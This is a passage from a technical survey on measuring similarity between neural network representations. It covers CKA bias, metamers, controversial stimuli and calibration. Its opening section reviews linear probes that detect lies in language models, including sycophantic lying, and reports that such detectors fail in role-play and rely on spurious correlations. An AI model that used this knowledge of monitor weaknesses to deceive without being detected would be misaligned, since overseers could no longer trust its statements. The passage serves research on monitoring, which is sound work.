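- In sycophantic lying, the model gives one answer when nobody has offered an opinion, then switches to a wrong answer that a user with claimed expertise prefers.
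- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the request and counts as the lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on both, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored below chance on ordinary statements, at 0.28, because its training data labelled true statements as lies. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so the probe picked up something related to literal truth.

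To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a cosine that takes account of how much the test data vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Across pairs of datasets, it predicted transfer almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores closely follow it will also do well, so the tight fit is less surprising than it looks. It does show that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide. Two probes can look nearly perpendicular because they differ in thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary.

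More recent results are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods, depending on the kind of probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on characters who assert false things, and reports failures in role-play and a reliance on spurious correlations. All eight probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. Developers call some of them deception probes, but these are effectively trained to detect lies, so a failure may reflect one probe's training set more than the model.

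### One shared direction or several

Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction can exist even when a probe trained on one dataset fails on others, because a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. After they removed the general directions, each dataset still had directions that worked almost exclusively on that dataset. A probe trained on one dataset can use a general direction, a specific one or a mixture, since all of them lower its training error.

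The argument against reading too much into failed transfer is sound, but success after joint training is weak evidence for a single shared code. When $c=1$ in the four-point example, a probe that reads unit 1 works everywhere. But its weights, (1, 0, 0), are also the average of (1, 0, 1), which works only when B is 0, and (1, 0, −1), which works only when B is 1. The four points therefore fit both one general code and two perpendicular ones, and joint training can't distinguish these descriptions. The evidence would be stronger if the joint probe also worked on a kind of lying absent from its training, but Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds.

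Interventions can help test whether a network codes a concept the same way across inputs. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with truth directions and measured how much it preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the preference slightly, and the general direction lowered it. They suggest that the model uses the specific directions and that the general one may be only a combination of them. But the effects were tiny. An average gain of 0.05 in log-probability makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Using only factual questions also favours directions learned from factual statements.

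How well a direction detects deception can also differ from how well it controls it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found such differences after training probes on lies that a model was told to tell and on lies that it told unprompted, and testing each probe on the other kind. A direction with no effect on the output could therefore still be a shared code that later layers don't use for that task.

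A better test of sharing is to make the same change under both conditions, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with their translations. If one feature turns singulars into plurals in both French and German, the two languages share something that the model uses. This test rules out surface cues that the model doesn't use, but not those it relies on. If a model judges truth partly by word association, changing the association direction will change its answers about both geography and chemistry. Researchers would still need negated statements to discover that the direction doesn't represent truth.

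## Testing whether two systems ignore the same changes

Negated statements can show that a truth probe relies on word association, but researchers had to suspect this before they could think of trying them. An optimiser can instead construct the test inputs, which can reveal differences between two systems that nobody predicted.

Natural inputs can hide such differences completely. If shape and colour always go together, as with the digits on matching backgrounds, a network that ignores colour and one that ignores shape can respond identically to every image. RSA, CKA and any fitted map would then give the pair a perfect score. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives a more realistic example, in which owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then learn to separate pets from wild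 animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, argue that the usual similarity scores can't detect this kind of difference even in principle. An invariance concerns what happens when the input changes, and those scores are calculated only from responses to a fixed set of inputs.

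### Model metamers

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour, because they produce the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) made metamers for image and audio networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at one layer of a network, but can otherwise differ from it.

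Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a much larger study. For images, the procedure was:

1. Record the activations $A$ that a natural image produces at the chosen layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise, which produces activations $A'$.
3. Keep the network's weights frozen and adjust the pixels by gradient descent, for 24,000 steps, to reduce $\lVert A-A'\rVert/\lVert A\rVert$.
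4. Keep the result only if its activations match far better than those of randomly paired images, and the network gives it the same label as the original.
5. Show it to people for 300 milliseconds and ask which of 16 categories it belongs to.

In a feedforward network, each layer depends only on earlier ones, so two images that produce the same activations at layer 5 also match at every later layer, including the output, though they can differ at layers 1 to 4. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object rather than judge whether the two images looked identical, because people can notice many differences that have nothing to do with recognising a dog.

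Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and people named at least about 89% of the natural images correctly. For most networks, metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals and people recognised them easily. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and were close to guessing at the last layers. This happened in all ten standard image classifiers, including some that were then among the best at predicting brain recordings. It also happened in two speech networks, where listeners chose among 793 words. Many metamers from late layers looked or sounded like noise. Poor optimisation doesn't explain the result, since the activations for metamers and originals usually correlated at close to 1, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

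Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Feather and colleagues point out that a network which copied its input would pass, because it would ignore nothing.

### Which changes to the networks helped

Training without labels did not solve the problem, nor did training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training helped much more. At each step, it finds a small change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Every adversarially trained image network that Feather and colleagues tested had more recognisable metamers than its standard counterpart, although metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

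Reducing aliasing also made some metamers more recognisable. Many networks shrink their image grid from layer to layer without blurring it first, which turns fine detail into false coarse patterns. In a version of AlexNet that blurred first, metamers from intermediate layers were much more recognisable, but those from the end of the network hardly improved. The 2019 study had found a similar pattern in audio networks.

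Robust networks don't necessarily have human-like invariances. Across 26 image networks, resistance to adversarial changes correlated with metamer recognition at 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks were higher on both. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. A robust network ignores some changes that people ignore, but it may also ignore changes that people notice.

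Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across networks and layers, people's recognition rates correlated closely with the average rates of the other networks. The invariances that people lack are therefore often specific to one network. Adversarial training made metamers easier for other networks to recognise, which suggests that it removes some of these network-specific invariances. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also supports the view that these invariances are network-specific. It reports that late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable, but that optimising one image for several networks can produce a natural-looking result.

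People might have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can check this with the same procedure, because it requires access to every activation, but *MAME* describes a search for human metamers that uses people's responses as feedback. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to the networks reduced these invariances, so recognition systems don't have to have them. They are right, but this doesn't tell us how many the human visual system has.

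### Scoring shared invariances

Nanda and colleagues turn the comparison between networks into a score, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR). For a set of images $X$, they construct a second set $X'$ that network A represents in nearly the same way, again starting from noise. They then measure how similarly network B represents the two sets:

$$\text{STIR}(B\mid A)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'}\text{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big), \qquad A(X')\approx A(X),$$

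averaging over $k$ repetitions.

The score depends on which network is used to construct the inputs. Suppose network A outputs only an object's shape and network B outputs its shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1. Four images have the (shape, colour) values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If we keep the shapes and change the colours to 1, −1, −1, 1, A's responses stay the same. B's old and new responses have the same shape values but uncorrelated colour values, so the CKA between them is 0.5. If we use B to construct the inputs instead, any images that B treats as identical must have the same shape. A therefore ignores every change that B ignores, and the score is 1.

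CKA is a questionable choice here. If we reverse all four colours instead, B responds differently to every image, yet CKA is 1 because the change is a reflection. Both sets of responses come from B, so the units already correspond and a plain distance would be stricter. Nanda and colleagues do report a useful second check, which is how often the two networks give the constructed images the same label. Their results for ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, measured at the second-to-last layer, were:

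| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same label on constructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard seeds (both directions) | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% |
| Two adversarially trained seeds (both directions) | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| One of each, images constructed for the adversarially trained one | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| One of each, images constructed for the standard one | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

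On ordinary images, CKA was slightly higher for the two standard networks than for the two adversarially trained ones, but the constructed images showed that only the adversarially trained pair ignored much the same changes. Shared invariance stayed high at all depths for that pair. For the standard networks it fell with depth, as agreement between distances did in Mehrer and colleagues' networks.

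Nanda and colleagues compared adversarial training with two other methods, TRADES and MART, that protect against the same small changes to the image. Networks trained by different methods mostly had STIR scores of only about 0.5, so they seem to become similarly robust in different ways.

All of these scores come from images constructed without trying to make them difficult for B. If the optimiser also pushes B's responses apart, STIR drops below 0.1 for every pair in the table. Almost any two networks therefore disagree on some images, and the worst case is of little use for ranking them.

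### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues search directly for disagreement between two networks' outputs. To find an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, they maximise

$$c=\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being present. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", and B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.1 to "7", the score is 0.8. Taking the minimum means that a high score requires both networks to be confident. Golan and colleagues started from noise and kept images that scored at least 0.75.

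Researchers can use such an image to decide between two models of human vision, because a person's label can match at most one of them. Designers of ordinary adversarial examples usually have to assume that their changes leave the correct label intact. That assumption isn't needed here, because people label the image afterwards.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Pairs of ordinary classifiers often produced images that looked meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. One classifier was trained on many non-digit images but still labelled the meaningless ones as digits with high confidence. The network that best predicted people's ratings learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. In a second experiment, which used small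 colour photographs, the best predictor was a network trained both to classify images and to model which images are likely.

None of the networks predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. The networks' ranking also depended on the images. On ordinary digits alone, the ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the network that ranked first overall.

If the search finds no controversial image, the two networks may divide up the images identically, or the optimiser may have failed. Nanda and colleagues found it much easier to make controversial images for two standard networks than for two adversarially trained ones, which fits the networks' STIR scores. The search compares only outputs, so it can't show at which layer the networks diverge.

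### Inputs unlike anything in training

An image that looks like noise is unlike anything a classifier or a person has learned to recognise. Training constrains a network mainly on inputs like its training data, so two networks could respond differently to noise for reasons that never affect how they respond to photographs.

Golan and colleagues reply that unfamiliar inputs are necessary because a network with enough parameters can match people's labels on familiar images while using the wrong cues, and new kinds of input reveal how it generalises. This is a good reply if we want to know whether two systems work in the same way, but less so if we want to predict whether they will agree on the next thousand photographs. The digit result also does not depend entirely on starting from noise, since the winning network kept its advantage when the search started from real handwritten digits.

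Another response is to add a penalty that keeps the constructed image natural-looking. Feather and colleagues tried one that favours smooth images. It made a standard network's metamers more recognisable, though less than adversarial training did, and the activations tended to match less closely. Feather and colleagues also object that such a penalty undermines the test, because it supplies some of the naturalness that the network was supposed to account for.

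Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* that the choice of penalty can change the conclusion. They used an automatic measure of perceived similarity to find how often a constructed image was closer to the original than to the noise it started from. For a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the figure was 0% with no penalty and 21% with one that favours natural-looking images. For an adversarially trained ResNet18, it was 63% and 79%. When they instead rewarded images for looking unlike the original, both networks scored about 1% or less. This result is partly built in, because the images were optimised to score badly on the same kind of measure. They recommend using no penalty when comparing networks.

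Even without a penalty, gradient descent finds only some of the inputs that a network treats alike. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients and finds late-layer images that differ more from the original than metamers do. When these images are made for standard networks, other networks still recognise them far more accurately than metamers. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a network ignores some change that people notice, but the proportion of metamers that are unrecognisable depends on the search as well as the network.

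### Why text is harder

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends metamers to networks that process graphs. Text poses a more basic problem because an optimiser can't gradually change "cat" into "dog" the way it can gradually brighten a pixel. It could adjust the vectors that a language model uses for words, but the new vectors might not correspond to any sentence.

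Controversial stimuli are easier to adapt. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) constructs pairs of sentences for which two language models strongly disagree about which sentence is more likely, then asks people which one they think is more likely. The pairs come either from a collection of existing sentences or from repeated edits to natural ones. Using existing sentences largely answers the objection that the inputs are unnatural, but it limits the search to disagreements that occur in the collection.

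Even a better search may not find exact text metamers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts always lead to different hidden states. If so, exact text metamers do not exist, and researchers must decide how close two hidden states need to be to count as a match. Image metamers are approximate too, but a small difference between two prompts' hidden states could be the part that records which prompt the model received.

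A model can also represent two inputs differently and still treat them alike for some purpose. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might do this, for example by coding a spoken word and its speaker along separate directions, like the two properties in the square of four points. A more useful text metamer for a language model might therefore match the hidden state only along the directions that matter for a particular task.

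## How similarity scores mislead and how to check them

Two tables of independent random numbers can have a CKA of 0.89, which looks like strong agreement, if each table has eight times as many units as inputs. We can't interpret a score without knowing what the same calculation gives for two systems that have nothing in common. That baseline depends on how wide the layers are and how many layer pairs the researchers tried. The choice of inputs can also raise a score far above the baseline.

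### Wide layers

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA compares the similarity tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is the sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of $d$ products of independent numbers, so its mean is 0 and its variance is $d$.

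In CKA's numerator, the $n$ diagonal products contribute about $nd^2$, and the off-diagonal products average to zero. In the denominator, the squared entries of each table add up to about $nd^2$ from the diagonal and $n^2d$ from the rest. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

This is 0.5 when a layer has as many units as there are inputs, and 0.89 when it has eight times as many. Subtracting each unit's mean barely changes the result.

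The agreement comes entirely from the diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself. In a wide layer, two random response vectors are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal and relatively small ones elsewhere, which is enough to make them nearly proportional.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the CKA score expected from unrelated layers of different widths. The approximation is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two layers' separate baselines. They also tested the effect of width by comparing a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. According to the approximation, CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, even though the tables are unrelated.

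Width also inflates real similarity. Suppose two layers would have a CKA of $c$ if we could show them unlimited inputs. If their variance is evenly spread, the same reasoning gives a score of about

$$\frac{nc+d}{n+d}$$

with $n$ inputs. A pair with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.63 when $d=n$ and 0.92 when $d=8n$. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the limiting case for Gaussian data: with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever its true value.

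Real layers usually concentrate their variance in some directions, which makes them behave as if they were narrower. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_i$, the same calculation works with $d$ replaced by $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For example, a layer with ten directions of variance 10 and ninety of variance 1 has 100 units but behaves like one with about 33. With 100 inputs, its baseline is about 0.25 instead of 0.5. Width still has a visible effect in real networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared image models from the same family on 1,024 photographs, the correction each pair needed rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

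### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA leaves out the entries that cause the problem. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two similarity tables with zeros on their diagonals, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $n$ ones. Define

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\mathring K_{ij}\mathring L_{ij}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

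The first term compares the off-diagonal entries. The other two do the job of centring without bringing the diagonal back. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}}.$$

Unlike ordinary CKA, the corrected score can be negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that publications have continued to use the uncorrected score.

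The correction removes the average error but leaves the random error, which is large when there are few inputs. The first example has four inputs, too few for debiased CKA to distinguish networks A and C. Their ordinary CKA is 0.78, but their debiased CKA is exactly 1, even though C stretches one unit threefold.

Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI responses to 720 photographs and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both classifiers, which would usually suggest that the later layers were more brain-like. But it also rose when they shuffled the brain responses to pair each with the wrong photograph. The correct pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI and no higher for MEG. Debiased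 CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data, and it showed no alignment for MEG.

With many inputs, the corrected baseline is very close to zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested debiased CKA on shuffled pairs, using 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and the score never exceeded 0.00054. For independent Gaussian data of the same sizes, ordinary CKA would be about 0.04 with 1,024 units and 0.08 with 2,048.

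A separate bias arises when the measured units are a small sample of a larger population. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) analyses that case.

### Chance levels of the other measures

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) has a chance level that does not depend on width. Each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If the two systems are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one system has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore

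$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}]=\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and $k=10$, the chance level for mKNN is about 0.01, so an mKNN of 0.1 would be ten times chance. The same score for CKA would be far below chance for random layers with 1,024 units.

Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated data for a wide range of measures:

| Measure | Score for unrelated data as width grows |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises towards 1 |
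| Procrustes similarity | Rises |
| Mean canonical correlation | Peaks when $d$ is close to $n$, then falls |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once $d$ reaches about $n$ |
| SVCCA | Changes little |
| RSA | Stays near 0 |
| mKNN | Stays near $k/(n-1)$ |

RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance before correlating. This protects it only against the effect of width, and it can still be badly misleading for other reasons.

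### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score will be by chance. Two models with 2 layers each give 4 pairs, and models with 20 and 50 layers give 1,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 4 pairs and 3.24 for 1,000.

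Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect is usually smaller. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound that doesn't assume independence. If each score has mean $\mu$ and its upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers is at most $\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. This bound grows slowly with $M$, and $\sigma$ is small when there are many inputs, so depth alone may add little to a score computed from thousands of photographs.

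Depth and width can inflate similarity scores together. Deeper models tend to be wider, which raises the chance level for every pair of layers, even before the search for the best match. If a model's layers differ in width, a search with ordinary CKA will also tend to favour the widest ones.

### Shuffling the inputs

One procedure can correct for both width and depth. Gröger and colleagues estimate what the whole analysis would produce by chance, including the search for the best layers:

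1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute every score and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort all the maxima, including $T_{\text{obs}}$, and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 values.
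6. Rescale the observed maximum:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20.

Step 2 uses the same shuffle for every layer because a model's layers resemble one another, and the shuffled data should preserve that resemblance. Calibrating the maximum itself is also important, because Gröger and colleagues still got an inflated result when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

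For linear CKA with evenly spread variance, the observed score is about $(nc+d)/(n+d)$ and the threshold is slightly above $d/(n+d)$. Substituting these into the rescaling formula gives approximately $c$, the score with unlimited inputs. This helps explain why calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA in simulations. Shuffling has the advantage of also working for measures with no known correction. It takes little compute for CKA because the similarity tables only need relabelling. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

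The shuffles also give a p-value, the share of the sorted scores at least as high as the observed one. A small p-value shows only that the systems have some relationship. With a thousand inputs, even a slight similarity can be statistically significant, so the size of the calibrated score is more informative. Gröger and colleagues used p-values and calibrated scores to re-examine whether large models are converging, and found that the trend toward convergence mostly disappeared for CKA but not for mKNN.

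### Inputs that come in groups

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the two systems were unrelated, every pairing of their responses would be equally likely. This assumption can fail when inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video or sentences from the same document. A thousand frames from ten videos may contain little more independent information than ten photographs. For grouped inputs, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which either reorder inputs within each group or move whole groups.

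The choice of shuffle also determines which claim the test supports. Networks P and Q from the earlier example both separate dogs from cars but arrange the photographs within each category differently, and their CKA is 0.97. Shuffling all six photographs usually mixes the dogs with the cars, which lowers the CKA, so 0.97 looks high by comparison. But shuffling only within categories gives an average CKA of 0.97 too. The score is therefore evidence that P and Q share the categories, but not that they share any finer structure.

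### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Shuffling also destroys agreement that comes from the inputs, such as the brightness of the beach photographs mentioned earlier, so the calibrated score can be above zero even if the networks have learned nothing. This may explain why the two language models with untrained weights described earlier had an average CKA of 0.67. Width could also have contributed, and a shuffled comparison would help separate the two effects.

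Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, address this problem by adjusting for the similarities between the raw inputs. The idea is to use regression to remove the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs' own similarity table predicts, then compare what is left. For instance, suppose two networks' tables correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with the table for the inputs. The correlation between the remainders is

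$$\frac{0.6-0.7^2}{1-0.7^2}=0.22.$$

After this adjustment, two ResNets with random weights scored 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned one. The random networks scored lower, as they should, but 0.43 is still high for networks that have learned nothing. The adjustment can remove only the similarities that the chosen input table captures. A random network also transforms its inputs nonlinearly, and two random networks with the same architecture may do so in similar ways. Reporting the score for untrained networks with the same architectures and inputs is therefore useful too.

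Gröger and colleagues report a more reassuring result. When they gave unrelated random networks the same inputs, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, so shared inputs don't always produce agreement. But those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no equivalent of beaches and bright skies, so we can't infer from this result what would happen with photographs or text.

Adjusting for the inputs can also remove real similarities in what the networks learned. If both have learned to use colour because it helps them recognise fruit, regression on a table of colour differences would remove that similarity.

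### One pixel and a high score

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a confounded set of inputs can mislead RSA. In its simplest example, two systems compare pairs of points on a plane, one by straight-line distance and the other by the angle between the points as seen from the origin.

If the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart in both distance and direction, and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. If the clusters are instead around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are just as far apart in distance but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

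They then produced the same effects in image classifiers. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and others on copies of the images in which a single added pixel indicated the category. The latter networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to use the pixel and little else.

The pixel's position depended on the image's category. In one version, Dujmović and colleagues arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them tracked the distances between categories in the normal network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this version's network and the normal network was about as high as between two normal networks. Other arrangements gave much lower scores. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

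Dujmović and colleagues used a similar method with recordings from monkeys. They added small patches to images from eight categories, positioning them so that the distances between patches reflected the distances between the categories in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

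In both experiments, the researchers designed the cue to copy the system they were comparing with, and such a match is unlikely to happen by accident. The RSA scores also mostly reflected categories. The monkey comparison used average distances between eight categories, although individual images gave similar results. The CIFAR-10 comparison used the five most typical images from each category, which would make differences within categories matter less.

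Their last experiment makes the problem more plausible. Using a well-known set of 92 images, they placed pixels according to the category hierarchy alone. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks that used only these pixels matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained network did. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were in random positions.

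Many ordinary features follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, texture and colour, so systems that use different features could arrange the categories in similar ways. Dujmović and colleagues call this kind of error "not just possible but also probable". That seems too strong, since they acknowledge they have not shown that such confounds drive the results of any existing study.

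None of the corrections described so far would detect the pixel's effect on the score. RSA has no width bias to remove, and the score would look highly significant when compared with scores from shuffled images. Regressing out the similarities between raw images would barely help, because changing one pixel hardly changes the distance between two photographs. Researchers have to change the suspected cue and see whether the score changes. If they don't suspect a particular cue, they can search for controversial stimuli.

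### Rankings that change with the dataset

A milder version of the modulation effect appears in ordinary comparisons. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another to check whether the same pairs of models were the most similar on both.

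Across pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking of model pairs on one dataset predicts the ranking on another fairly well, but it accounts for only a little over half of the variance. Model pairs with middling similarity varied the most. Results on some datasets, especially medical images and photographs of aircraft, correlated poorly with results on nearly all the others.

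Training objective had the largest effect on how consistent the similarities were across datasets. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent, and those between models trained on captions and models trained on category labels were the least. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and labels specialize a model's features to particular categories, so the features carry over less well to images outside them.

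This is plausible, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data. For example, only the caption-trained models used the largest datasets. The researchers also took activations from different kinds of layer depending on the objective, and they note that the layers used for self-supervised models may be further from the task.

The relationship between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. A researcher's conclusion about whether good performance requires a particular representation could therefore depend on which dataset they used.

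### Testing the measures on known answers

We can test a measure by applying it to two systems whose relationship we already know. Kornblith and colleagues did this by checking whether CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds. But for many important comparisons, nobody agrees on the right answer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that popular measures give conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in seed learn similar representations.

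A good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. These requirements can conflict. The layer from before has ten directions of variance 10 and ninety of variance 1. If we delete the ninety weak directions, linear CKA between the original and the reduced layer is 0.96, and the cosine from the Procrustes method is 0.73. If the network needs one of the weak directions to recognise a rare disease, the deletion causes a serious loss but barely lowers CKA.

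Now suppose two seeds share the ten strong directions, but their weak directions are unrelated and have no effect on the output. CKA is 0.92 and the Procrustes cosine is 0.53. This time CKA is closer to what we want. Activations alone don't show whether the weak directions matter, so no way of weighting those directions based only on activations can be right in both cases.

A similarity measure can also make equivalent networks look different. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that structure irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA, so that two functionally equivalent networks appear to have arbitrarily different representations. It proves similar results for linear CKA. In an image classifier, this irrelevant structure could be the arrangement of images within a category.

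A few inputs can also dominate the score. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the inputs can raise or lower CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. In the extreme case, if two otherwise unrelated networks both place one blank image far from everything else, CKA between them approaches 1 as that distance grows. mKNN changes little, because the blank image is only one of many inputs.

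Model recovery is a more demanding test. Researchers generate artificial data from one of several candidate models, run their usual comparison, and check whether it identifies the model that produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this for simulated human judgements about triplets of items. The comparison identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. The highest-scoring model can therefore be the wrong one, and more data may not fix this.

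Earlier recovery tests of network models of the brain mostly used noiseless activations as the artificial data, which makes recovery easier. Han and colleagues ran one of these tests on linear CKA in 2023. Murphy and colleagues describe its success as reasonable, but under unrealistically ideal conditions.

Using several measures helps only if they can fail in different ways. A 2024 comparison cited in *Contravariance Theory* found that scores from penalised regression, RSA and CKA had correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 with each other across a large set of models. One measure therefore explains only about half of the variance in another, so the choice of measure can easily change which model looks best. Agreement between RSA and CKA is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both compare the distances between inputs, so the same confounded images can mislead both.

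### A checking procedure

The order of these checks matters, because the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. State the claim before computing anything. "The networks agree about categories" and "the networks agree about individual images" need different baselines. Choose the measure, the inputs and the layers to search at the same time.
2. Compare the number of inputs with the widths of the layers. For linear CKA, use the debiased version. For mKNN, report $k$ and $n$.
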